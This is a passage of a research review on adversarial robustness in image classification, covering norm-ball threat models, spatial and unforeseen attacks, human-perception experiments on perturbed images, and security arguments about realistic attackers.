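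Union accuracy scores are hard to compare. The term usually means the share of images that withstand every attack, but *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of the L∞ and L2 scores, which can't be lower than that share and is usually higher. Perturbation budgets also vary. *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 for two sets of budgets, one with an L∞ budget of 2/255 and the other with 8/255.

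For undefended networks, attacks in different norms overlap more than the shapes of the balls suggest. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran three L1 attacks while capping the change to any single value. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the attacks kept at least 95% of their success with a cap of 32/255 or less. In 11 of the 18, a cap of 8/255 or less was enough, so these perturbations also fit inside the usual L∞ ball for CIFAR-10. Results varied more for adversarially trained networks, possibly because L∞ training removes the weakness to spread-out perturbations but not to concentrated ones.

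### Rotations and translations

Rotating or shifting an image slightly can change many pixel values a lot while hardly affecting what a person sees. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate each image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its width, which is three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker chooses only three numbers (the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts), so they could try a grid of 775 combinations for every image.

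| Network | Clean accuracy | Worst of 10 random tries | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ training | 98.7% | 51.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training | 80.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Trying ten random rotations and translations, which requires no knowledge of the network, was enough to fool the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on most images. When Engstrom and colleagues padded the images so that no part left the frame, accuracy under the full search was still only 6.6%, so cropping alone did not cause the failures.

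On MNIST, training in the L∞ ball made the network much easier to fool with shifts and rotations. Most of the difference came from shifts. Against shifts alone, the L∞-trained network scored 34.1% and the ordinary one 89.8%, while against rotations alone both scored about 71 or 72%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest an explanation, again based on the constructed data. To resist L∞ attacks there, a classifier has to rely on the one reliable feature, but a shift of up to three pixels can move that feature to any of 49 positions. If the classifier ignores those positions, it resists the shift but has to use the weak features, which an L∞ attacker can reverse. On CIFAR-10, however, the L∞-trained network did slightly better than the ordinary one.

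Gradient attacks work poorly here. The loss has many separate peaks of very different heights, unlike the loss inside an L∞ ball. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PGD on the angle and shift reduced accuracy only to 62.7%, while the full search reduced it to 2.8%, so a test that relied on PGD would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

Training against the worst case still worked. Engstrom and colleagues trained models on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, and at test time took a vote over the model's predictions on several transformed copies. Accuracy under the full search rose from 26% to 98% on MNIST, from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet. This supports Mądry's view that a defender can use the same formula with a different set of perturbations.

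A defender who trains a network against several kinds of attack must still anticipate combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on both L∞ attacks and rotations with shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker could choose either kind for each image, but 56.0% when the attacker could mix weaker versions of the two. Mixing L∞ and L1 perturbations lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

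### Patches, backgrounds and lines

An adversarial patch is a pattern, often as visible as a sticker, that the attacker places over part of a picture. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224-by-224 photograph. If it changes each of the 7,500 color values it covers by half the range, the change has an L2 norm of about 43, far outside the usual L2 balls. An L0 ball that allows 7,500 changed values would include the patch, but it would also include every way of scattering that many changes across the photograph, so a defender who trained against the whole ball would be preparing for much more than patches.

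Gilmer and colleagues tried two attacks that visibly changed the image on Mądry's MNIST network. They required only that each digit remain clearly recognisable, to model an attacker trying to get a prohibited picture past a filter. In the first attack, they treated every pixel within two steps of a bright one as part of the digit and changed only the rest, which reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. In the second, they drew a line across the image in a random direction and tried another if the network still answered correctly. This attack required no access to weights or training data and no knowledge of machine learning, and it took a median of six queries to find an error.

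The changed images were so far from the originals, in every norm, that a ball large enough to contain them would also contain other digits. Improving robustness inside the ball is therefore unlikely to stop these attacks. MNIST is an extreme case because its backgrounds are almost all blank, so the network was never trained on images with anything there. The same attack might work less well on photographs, which have varied backgrounds.

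### Attacks the defender has not seen

These experiments each use an attack chosen to expose a weakness, so they can't show how well robustness carries over in general. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen attacker as one who can do everything the defender trained against and more. By this definition, a network's true robust accuracy can't exceed its accuracy against the attacks used in training, and the question is how much lower it is.

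Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a broader test for ImageNet-100 with six attacks:

- L1 perturbations
- a smooth warp that moves each pixel a short distance
- changes to the frequency coefficients that a JPEG file stores
- simulated fog
- simulated snow
- a striped texture known as Gabor noise

The attacker optimises each attack against the network, for example by choosing the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. For each attack, Kang and colleagues averaged the network's accuracy over six strengths and divided it by the accuracy of networks trained against that attack. A score of 100 means the network is as accurate as the networks trained against the attack. The last column below averages the six scores.

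| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Score against the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues concluded that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks, but the results in their table are more favourable. L∞ training at 4/255 tripled the score, and L2 training more than tripled it. Two of the six attacks are similar to the training attacks, since one uses the L1 norm and the other, the JPEG attack, uses an L∞ ball around the stored coefficients. But L2 training also helped substantially against warping, snow and Gabor noise.

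As the L∞ budget grows from 4/255 to 16/255, the L∞ score rises by 17 points while the score against the other attacks falls by almost five. Anyone who tested only with L∞ attacks would therefore choose a network that does worse against the others. Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

*MultiRobustBench* (2023) extended this kind of test to 16 defended models and nine types of attack, including colour changes, each at 20 strengths. The models did reasonably well on average but much worse against the most damaging attack. The average matters if attacks arrive at random, but an attacker who can choose will look for the attack that the model handles worst.

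### Natural corruptions

One might expect a network that handles worst-case perturbations to also handle fog and camera noise, which nobody designs to fool a classifier. Training against perturbations in the ball helps with noise and other disturbances that vary sharply from pixel to pixel. Ford and colleagues' geometry predicts the improvement on noise.

Adversarial training can, however, make networks worse at handling fog, which smoothly lightens large areas of an image and reduces contrast. The training lowered one network's accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%, and it also made networks worse at handling other low-contrast images. In Kang and colleagues' results, fog was the only attack against which L2 training brought no substantial improvement. This may be because adversarially trained networks depend less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which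 fog disturbs.

Robustness can also improve without adversarial training. Kang and colleagues tested AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image transformations. It raised a standard network's score against the six attacks from 13.2 to 23.2, with gains against both fog and snow, and slightly improved clean accuracy. Pretraining on about a billion extra images raised a larger network's score from 13.4 to 19.0. Both scores were far below the 50.7 from L2 training, and AugMix scored only 6.1 against L∞ attacks. Croce and colleagues rank models for common corruptions separately from those for L∞ and L2 attacks, which is sensible because the same training can affect them very differently.

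### Other benefits of training in the ball

Mangal and colleagues argue that robustness in the ball is worth having even if no attacker stays inside it. One of their reasons is transfer learning, in which developers adapt a network trained on one large dataset to another task. In 2020 Hadi Salman and colleagues found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks were often better starting points than ordinary ones, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. This would be expected if faint patterns that help on ImageNet are less useful elsewhere.

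Adversarially trained networks are also easier to interpret. The gradient of an ordinary network's loss, plotted as a picture, looks mostly like noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with visible features of the image, such as the outline of an animal. Mangal and colleagues connect this to what they call conceptual soundness, meaning that a model's predictions are based on grounds a person would accept. A model is not conceptually sound if meaningless noise changes its output, or if it labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture, even if tennis balls usually appeared with dogs in its training data.

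These benefits are good reasons to train on perturbations within a norm ball, but they are little help in choosing the ball and little evidence about security. A developer who wants a better starting point for another task can try several perturbation budgets and keep the one that works best, whether or not an attacker would stay within any of them.

Mangal and colleagues also call this kind of robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds, because researchers can reuse its methods with a ball defined on something other than pixels. For example, limits on an image's rotation angle and its horizontal and vertical shift form a small ball, or box, in three dimensions. Kang and colleagues' warp similarly limits how far each pixel may move. The argument is convincing for the methods, although a new set of allowed changes may need a new attack, as PGD's failure on rotations showed. The robustness itself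 carries over only partly. L2 training helped against snow, but L∞ training made the MNIST network far worse at handling shifts.

### Other definitions of a small change

If the ball is the wrong shape, one remedy is a better measure of distance. LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance, compares two images by how differently a trained network responds to them. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers against attacks limited by such a distance, then tested the classifiers on five types of attack not used in training. Against all five together, accuracy was more than double that of the next best model. This result is among the best evidence that a different training target can improve robustness more broadly.

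Learned distances such as LPIPS can distinguish between perturbations of equal norm, whether or not they match human judgement. Shirian and colleagues found that capping L1 attacks on ImageNet could lower their LPIPS distance while leaving most of them successful. Mangal and colleagues object that a learned distance is itself a neural network, so an attacker may be able to fool the classifier and the distance measure together. A certificate based on such a distance could then cover a change that a person would consider large. This is a strong objection to using learned distances in proofs, but a weaker one to training with them.

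The Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into another, so a slight shift of an image counts as a small change. Eric Wong and colleagues proposed using it for adversarial examples in 2019, with a budget that let the attacker move 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel. Their attack reduced ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to 3% accuracy, and adversarial training raised the figure to 76%. A year later, Kaiwen Wu, Allen Wang and Yaoliang Yu showed that the attack had been weak. At a budget 20 times smaller, it left a network with 65.6% accuracy, while their new attack left it with 3.4%. The 76% is therefore probably much too high. Accuracy under a new distance measure isn't very informative until researchers have developed strong attacks for it, which they have had years to do for L∞.

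Researchers can also propose new distances before any matching threat is known. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, Levine and Feizi (2022) gave certificates for measures with p between 0 and 1, but acknowledged that such attacks had yet to emerge in practice. They suggested that these measures might suit physical attacks that replace some pixels entirely and slightly affect others.

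A more radical proposal drops the distance limit. In 2018 Tom Brown and colleagues, including Carlini and Goodfellow, designed a contest in which a classifier had to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any image, as long as people agreed that it clearly showed one or the other, and a single confident mistake defeated the defence. These rules are much closer to the broad meaning of "adversarial example". But people have to judge the submitted images, which brings back the labelling work that the norm ball was meant to avoid, and the contest did not replace norm-ball benchmarks such as RobustBench.

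## Experiments on human perception

Two claims about people support the norm-ball threat model. The first is that people don't notice changes inside the ball. The second, label constancy, is that these changes never alter what an image shows. Goodfellow needed only label constancy, but Gilmer and colleagues found that much of the literature on defences also assumes that people don't notice the changes.

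### Whether the norm predicts what people notice

An image of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and alternately black (0) and white (1), looks the same to a person after it is shifted sideways by one pixel. But the shift turns every black column white and every white column black, so the L∞ distance between the two images is 1 and, for images the size of those in CIFAR-10, the L2 distance is 55.4. Both are the largest distances possible. A plain grey image is 0.5 from the original in L∞ and 27.7 in L2, so in both norms it is closer to the original than the shifted stripes are.

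Two images can look alike without being close in L∞ or L2 distance. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples from CIFAR-10, photographs of a dog and a horse that look much the same after a slight rotation and shift. The distance between the original and the transformed image is at least 0.87 in L∞ and at least 15.8 in L2 in both cases.

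Sharif and colleagues then tested the converse, whether images that are close in a norm always look alike. They recruited 399 people online, and each person sorted 25 images into ten classes. For each norm, one group saw original images, and a second saw images altered to fool a network. A third group saw images altered by a similar amount but meant to mislead people as well.

| Norm and dataset | Size of the change | Human accuracy, originals | Attack on the network | Attack on the network and people |
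|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a member of the team edited each image by hand, changing about 35 of its 784 pixels on average. For the photographs, a program made both kinds of attack. It favoured images with high structural similarity to the original for the second group and low similarity for the third. Structural similarity is a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. The perturbations had the same norm, but people's accuracy differed by 32 points in L2 and 43 points in L∞.

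The experiments used large budgets for photographs. An L∞ budget of 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps, three times the standard 8, and an L2 budget of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller budgets might not fool people. Asking people to label pictures is also a coarse test of whether they can see the changes, because a person can notice that something is wrong with a picture of a dog and still label it a dog.

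*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which ten people looked at 40 images, each changed by up to 16 brightness steps using one of four attacks, and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Since everyone had to pick exactly half, these figures show which attacks were more visible, but not how often people would notice them. In a separate test that included clean images, people flagged 42% of the images from one of the less visible attacks when the limit was 16 steps and 27% when it was 8.

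Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether people notice a perturbation also depends on how long they look and whether they are trying to find a difference. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* describes a survey of 330 people in which the instructions used an image perturbed by 8/255 as the example of a highly perturbed one. A perturbation of that size, the standard budget for CIFAR-10, may be hard to notice in passing but is visible to someone who has been told what to look for.

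*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, by Sen, Zhu and colleagues, also found that pixel norms don't match what people see. Other measures can do better, but one that works well on some attacks may fail on others. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposed learned distances as training targets, and one of these had a correlation of 0.94 with human judgements of several attacks. But *SCOOTER* (2025), a study of attacks with no norm limit, found that even the most promising measure rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's ratings.

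A change can also be obvious without affecting the label. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports an experiment in which six people classified photographs overlaid with geometric patterns, choosing among ten classes. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of difficulty, while most of the models tested got much worse. Whether people notice a change is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier should withstand it.

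### Changing the label inside the ball

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested label constancy by reversing the usual attack. They changed what a picture shows without changing the model's answer, and called the results invariance adversarial examples.

Their program starts with an MNIST digit and searches the training set for a similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations to line the two up. It then changes the original to look more like that digit, within the perturbation limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

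| Norm and budget | Success rate, program | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels in successful attacks | 55% | – |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can change how people read an MNIST digit without completely changing any pixel. The attacker can raise a blank pixel from 0 to 0.4 and lower a fully inked one from 1 to 0.6, which makes a new stroke almost as bright as an old one the attacker has tried to erase. The standard budget of 0.3 had seemed safe because Goodfellow found no digits of different classes closer than 0.76, but he compared only existing digits, and an attacker can create new ones.

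Tramèr and colleagues then tested whether models gave the altered images the same new label as people did. On the successful images that the program made at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network that had undergone adversarial training at that budget never agreed with them. These percentages are rough because they come from only about 21 images, but the undefended network also agreed with people more often on the L0 images, at 80% compared with between 27% and 58% for the defended networks. Training with larger budgets reduced agreement, and even networks trained to resist L∞ perturbations below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended one.

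One of the models was certified to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set at an L∞ budget of 0.4. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The certificate was valid, but it was based on the original labels. People had changed their label for 88% of the altered images, so any model that kept its original answers throughout the ball would have scored about 12%. The result is stronger evidence that the budget is too large than that this model is flawed.

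### How a model can be too stable

No single radius of stability guarantees the right answer when a harmless change to an image is larger than one that changes which digit it shows. Suppose the smallest change that turns a 3 into a 5 has a length of 2, while some harmless background static has a length of 4. A model that is stable up to 4 will give the same answer with or without the static, but it will also classify the 5 as a 3. If it is stable only up to 1.9, it may still fail on the static.

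A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one that always avoids this conflict is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Anyone with such a distance could classify an image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. The proof rules out a perfect distance, but not one that is good enough for a particular task.

Ordinary tests don't reveal excessive stability because they contain few images that would expose it. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost entirely black and white. The number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, and an L∞ change of 0.4 hardly affects the count. A model can use this count to get high robust accuracy, even though the amount of ink doesn't define an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues included small shifts and rotations in adversarial training, the models'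 labels matched people's more often, but models trained with large budgets still matched them less often than an undefended network did.

This is strong evidence about MNIST at budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, but much weaker evidence about photographs. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet picture in which an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same L2 norm is imperceptible, but that change is far larger than the budgets researchers normally use. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes that leave a model's answer the same. It assumes that people's accuracy falls faster than the model's, and describes this assumption as untested.

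### Perturbations that influence people

People may also respond to perturbations that researchers designed only to fool networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer that imitates the blurring in the eye to each of ten networks, then made perturbations that fooled all ten at once. They limited the perturbations to an L∞ budget of 32 brightness steps. They showed each image to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed it with flashes of random noise, and asked a simple question such as "cat or dog?"

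People made more mistakes on the attacked images than on the originals. To test whether this was only because the perturbations made the pictures harder to see, the researchers also added each perturbation upside down. The flipped version had the same size and texture but caused fewer mistakes. In another test, both answer choices were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the targeted class more often than expected by chance.

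Elsayed and colleagues defined the correct answer as the one people give when they have unlimited time. Under that condition, people generally still saw the original class, so by this definition the attack had fooled people with limited time without changing the true class.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used budgets of 2 to 16 brightness steps. In one of their experiments, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different wrong class. They were asked, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. At a budget of 2, people chose the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose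 it 85.3% of the time.

The effect on people was reliable and grew with the budget, but was tiny compared with the effect on networks. The question was also designed to reveal the effect, since the omelette itself gives no reason to prefer either picture. When people had to label a single image, they made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16. Subtle perturbations made with ordinary networks can therefore influence people's choices without undermining label constancy.

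Earlier studies disagreed about how similarly people and networks respond to adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could predict the labels machines would give many kinds of fooling image, including some that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and that people may have been making educated guesses from colours and the limited choice of answers. With better controls, agreement fell to near chance. The comparisons by Veerabadran and colleagues are less open to this objection because both pictures in a pair show the same thing.

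Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks have a much larger effect on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, perturbed photographs of animals with an L2 budget of up to 30, a size at which random noise does not stop people recognising the object. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine categories. Perturbations from an ordinary network barely affected their answers. With perturbations from a network adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing.

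Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on very brief viewing. The budget of 30 is still large, since spreading it evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by about 20 brightness steps. But the targeted attack began to work at a budget of about 9, which is less than the L2 length of 12.2 produced by changing every value by 8 steps. Gaziv and colleagues found weaker effects with networks trained on L∞ attacks, so this comparison does not prove that the L∞ ball contains equally effective perturbations.

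### Matching human perception

Gaziv and colleagues found that human perception is not stable throughout a ball of that size. This complicates the case for human vision as proof that a classifier can be both accurate and stable, which is how researchers often treat it. If an attacker changes an image of a dog so that people see a cat even when they look carefully, a model that matches human perception should answer "cat", but the norm-ball score would count that answer as an error. Matching human perception and improving the norm-ball score are therefore compatible goals only when the budget is too small for such changes.

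Training for robustness also does not reliably make a model classify images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each. The four robust classifiers predicted individual participants' choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted them 85.0 to 86.8% of the time.

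The experiment's design partly explains the low scores. When two models give opposite answers to a question with two options, exactly one of them matches the person's answer, so their average agreement is 50% however human-like they are. The more informative result is that none of the four models did clearly better than the others. The researchers also tested 17 other models, which agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time on the same images. Robust training may make a network's perturbations more meaningful to people, but it leaves large differences between how networks and people classify unusual images.

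### Human accuracy at the standard budget

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how often attacks change the label at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members labelled the attacked versions of these images and then the originals, and their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. Assuming that people would correctly label the other 7,371 images, the team estimated average human accuracy at 90.46%.

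The study shows that label constancy sometimes fails at a budget that researchers had generally considered safe. It does not measure human robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the model, and an attack targeting the raters might have fooled them more often. There were also only three raters, and they knew the project.

To estimate how often the images no longer showed their original class, Bartoldson and colleagues added GPT-4 as a fourth rater. They called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. The other 1,902 (72%) were valid, so invalid images account for only a minority of the model's errors.

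Removing the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so bad labels do not explain why the model does worse than people. They do make the benchmark look further from solved than it is.

In 39% of the invalid images, about 280, most of the human raters saw the same wrong class as the model. A model could assign the original class to these only by contradicting what people see. In the rest, no object was clear. A model might still recover the original class from evidence that people miss, and it's hard to call that a fault. A perfect score is therefore the wrong goal for at least about 3% of the test images, and possibly for 7%. The true figures could be higher, since these images come from attacks on a single model and attacks on another model could produce different ones.

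A less formal test suggests that the problem extends beyond CIFAR-10. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that an audience was shown two CIFAR-100 images, one of a house and one of the sea, that an attack had changed within the 8/255 budget. Given a short list of classes, most people saw the house as a road and the sea as a mountain, as the model did. Both attacks count as successful under the standard rules.

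## Arguments from security scenarios

Whether people can see a perturbation matters for security only if some attacker needs to go unnoticed. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues looked for such attackers by taking systems that people already have reasons to attack, writing down what each attacker wants and can do, and checking whether the norm-ball rules fit. They argued that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. They described their own examples as sketches, not full analyses of those systems.

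### Five kinds of permitted input

Their classification depends on what the attacker may submit and whether the attacker can choose the starting point.

| Permitted input | Starting point | Constraint on the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | Nobody can tell it from the original | No convincing example |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | It still shows the same thing | Pirating a pay-per-view boxing match |
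| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | It looks or sounds genuine to a person | A hidden command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Free choice | It carries a certain kind of content | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Free choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone |

In the boxing example, an automated system looks for streams that match the copyrighted broadcast. Pirates try to evade it by cropping the picture, adding a border or filming a television screen. Their viewers can see the changes but don't mind, because they want to watch the fight for free. Someone who posts intimate pictures of another person to harass them can also make visible changes, as long as the pictures still clearly show that person.

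Gilmer and colleagues admit that the voice-assistant example, in which a television advertisement contains a hidden command to buy something, needs extra assumptions. The advertisement has to sound innocent only if somebody is listening, and then the device must not confirm the order aloud, or the listener will notice anyway. A more convincing example is a group of people banned from a building with face-recognition cameras and guards who don't know the banned faces but watch for anything suspicious. Any member of the group can try to get in, wearing any disguise that passes for a bare face, so there is no particular image from which to measure a perturbation.

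Spammers and malware authors can build their inputs from scratch, as long as the advertisement is readable or the malware does its damage. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera.

They found no convincing case in which the altered image had to be indistinguishable from the original. A less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change will make a visible one or start from a different image. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes a possible exception, in which an attacker spreads altered but harmless pictures online so that a safety filter rejects requests from people who unknowingly reuse them. The changes have to be invisible so that people keep sharing the pictures, although the attacker can still choose which pictures to alter.

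Gilmer and colleagues exempt from this criticism earlier spam research that used a norm to limit the number of changed features, because it gave a realistic reason for the limit. In that research, as in the 2004 game of Dalvi and colleagues, distance represents a real burden on the spammer.

### The stop sign

Defence papers often motivate the norm-ball rules with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down avoids the problems of a perturbed sign, which takes expertise to make, may not fool the model in a particular car, and may stop working when the light or the viewing angle changes.

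Self-driving cars also have to handle signs blown over by the wind, junctions with missing signs, and pedestrians wearing T-shirts with road signs on them. Designers therefore need a control system that stays safe when sign recognition fails. If they have one, it isn't obvious that they should accept more mistakes on ordinary signs to gain stability under tiny perturbations. Carlini and colleagues add that few people have a financial motive to make self-driving cars crash.

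This argument shows that perturbing the sign is rarely the easiest attack, but not that it is harmless. People notice a fallen sign and put it back up, while a sign that looks normal to them could mislead cars for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can strengthen the attack, but they argue that the attacker doesn't depend on it, and that a defence against small changes doesn't help when the sign is covered with a bag or has fallen over.

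They make similar objections to three other common examples:

- An altered number plate could make a speed camera misread it, but a person may review the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate, or some mud, defeats the reviewer as well.
- An altered cheque could make a cash machine read a larger amount, but the bank will reverse the payment once a teller looks at the image.
- Specially printed glasses could make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone with access, but a guard who compares the two faces will see the difference. A good mask could fool both.

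In all three cases, the attacker gains little because a person checks the machine's decision. The objection is weaker where an operator has removed that check to save money.

### Attacking with untouched inputs

The simplest attack in the paper is the test-set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unperturbed inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every model with a non-zero error rate is vulnerable to it, and a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes it easier.

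Adversarial training made errors on clean images easier to find in the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017. The ordinary network misclassified 4.8% of clean images, so an attacker would need to try about 21 random clean images on average to find an error. The adversarially trained network misclassified 12.7%, so the attacker would need about eight.

A skilled attacker who can switch images does even better. The defended network's robust accuracy was at most 45.8%, so an attacker who perturbs each image within the budget would need fewer than two images on average. Against the best CIFAR-10 models of 2026, which have a robust accuracy of about 74%, the attacker would still need only about four. High robust accuracy is much more useful against an attacker who has to succeed with one particular image.

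People without training in machine learning already use this approach for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures from Twitter that fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs in photographs. The pictures included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog review of their paper, concludes that the first threat to plan for is "an army of internet trolls trying all sorts of stupid things".

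However, the test-set attack doesn't suit every attacker. A troll with a folder of prohibited pictures can upload them one by one until the filter misses one, but a pirate who wants to stream a particular match can't replace it with a picture that the detector happens to get wrong. Account bans also make repeated attempts harder. Lower clean accuracy is therefore a serious security problem when attackers can choose among many inputs, and a smaller one when they can't.

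### Goodfellow's dissent and the 7.1% threshold

The paper goes further and advises readers to assume that any loss of clean accuracy makes a system less secure. It also argues that a classifier should be easier to attack if its errors fill a larger volume of the space open to the attacker. Goodfellow, who wrote the paper with Gilmer and colleagues, disagrees in a subsection of his own.

He argues that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant. For security, it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it reliably and use it against other models. The fast gradient sign method produces only one point for each image at a given perturbation budget. These points have no volume, so random testing would never hit one, but an attacker can compute them directly and an undefended model gets most of them wrong.

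Goodfellow also points out that a random test set does not represent the conditions a deployed model will face. Assuming that attackers are never present is too optimistic, and assuming that they always are is too pessimistic, so developers should estimate how often attacks will occur and choose the model that does best at that rate.

The paper illustrates this with the comparison that Goodfellow also used in his 2018 lecture, between an undefended ImageNet network and the defence from *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. If a defence lowers clean accuracy by c points and raises accuracy under attack by g points, and all errors cost the same, it pays only when the share of inputs that are attacks exceeds

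$$p^*=\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

The defence raised accuracy under attack from 0.7% to 27.9%, a gain g of 27.2 points. With that gain, the reported threshold of 7.1% implies a loss of about two points in clean accuracy. A third network, trained with PGD but without the new defence, was not the best choice at any attack rate.

The threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the defence reduces total harm once attacks exceed about 0.8% of inputs. In a spam filter, an ordinary error may do more harm than a successful attack, because losing an important email is worse than letting an advertisement through.

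The result also depends on the strength of the attack used to measure g. The 27.9% came from attacks of at most ten steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the models the defence's designers had released, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The designers replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. If those models were equally weak, g would be at most 0.6, and the defence would help overall only if more than three-quarters of all inputs were attacks.

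Later defences are much stronger, but undefended models have improved too. If the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets nothing right under attack, the leading model on RobustBench in April 2026 is more accurate overall only when more than about 7.3% of inputs are attacked. For ImageNet, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 16 or 17%.

These thresholds count only attacks inside the ball. A pirate who crops the picture does not add to p, because the defence wasn't built or tested for cropping. The calculation is a good way to choose between models for any kind of attack, but if real attackers rarely use small perturbations, it favours the undefended model.

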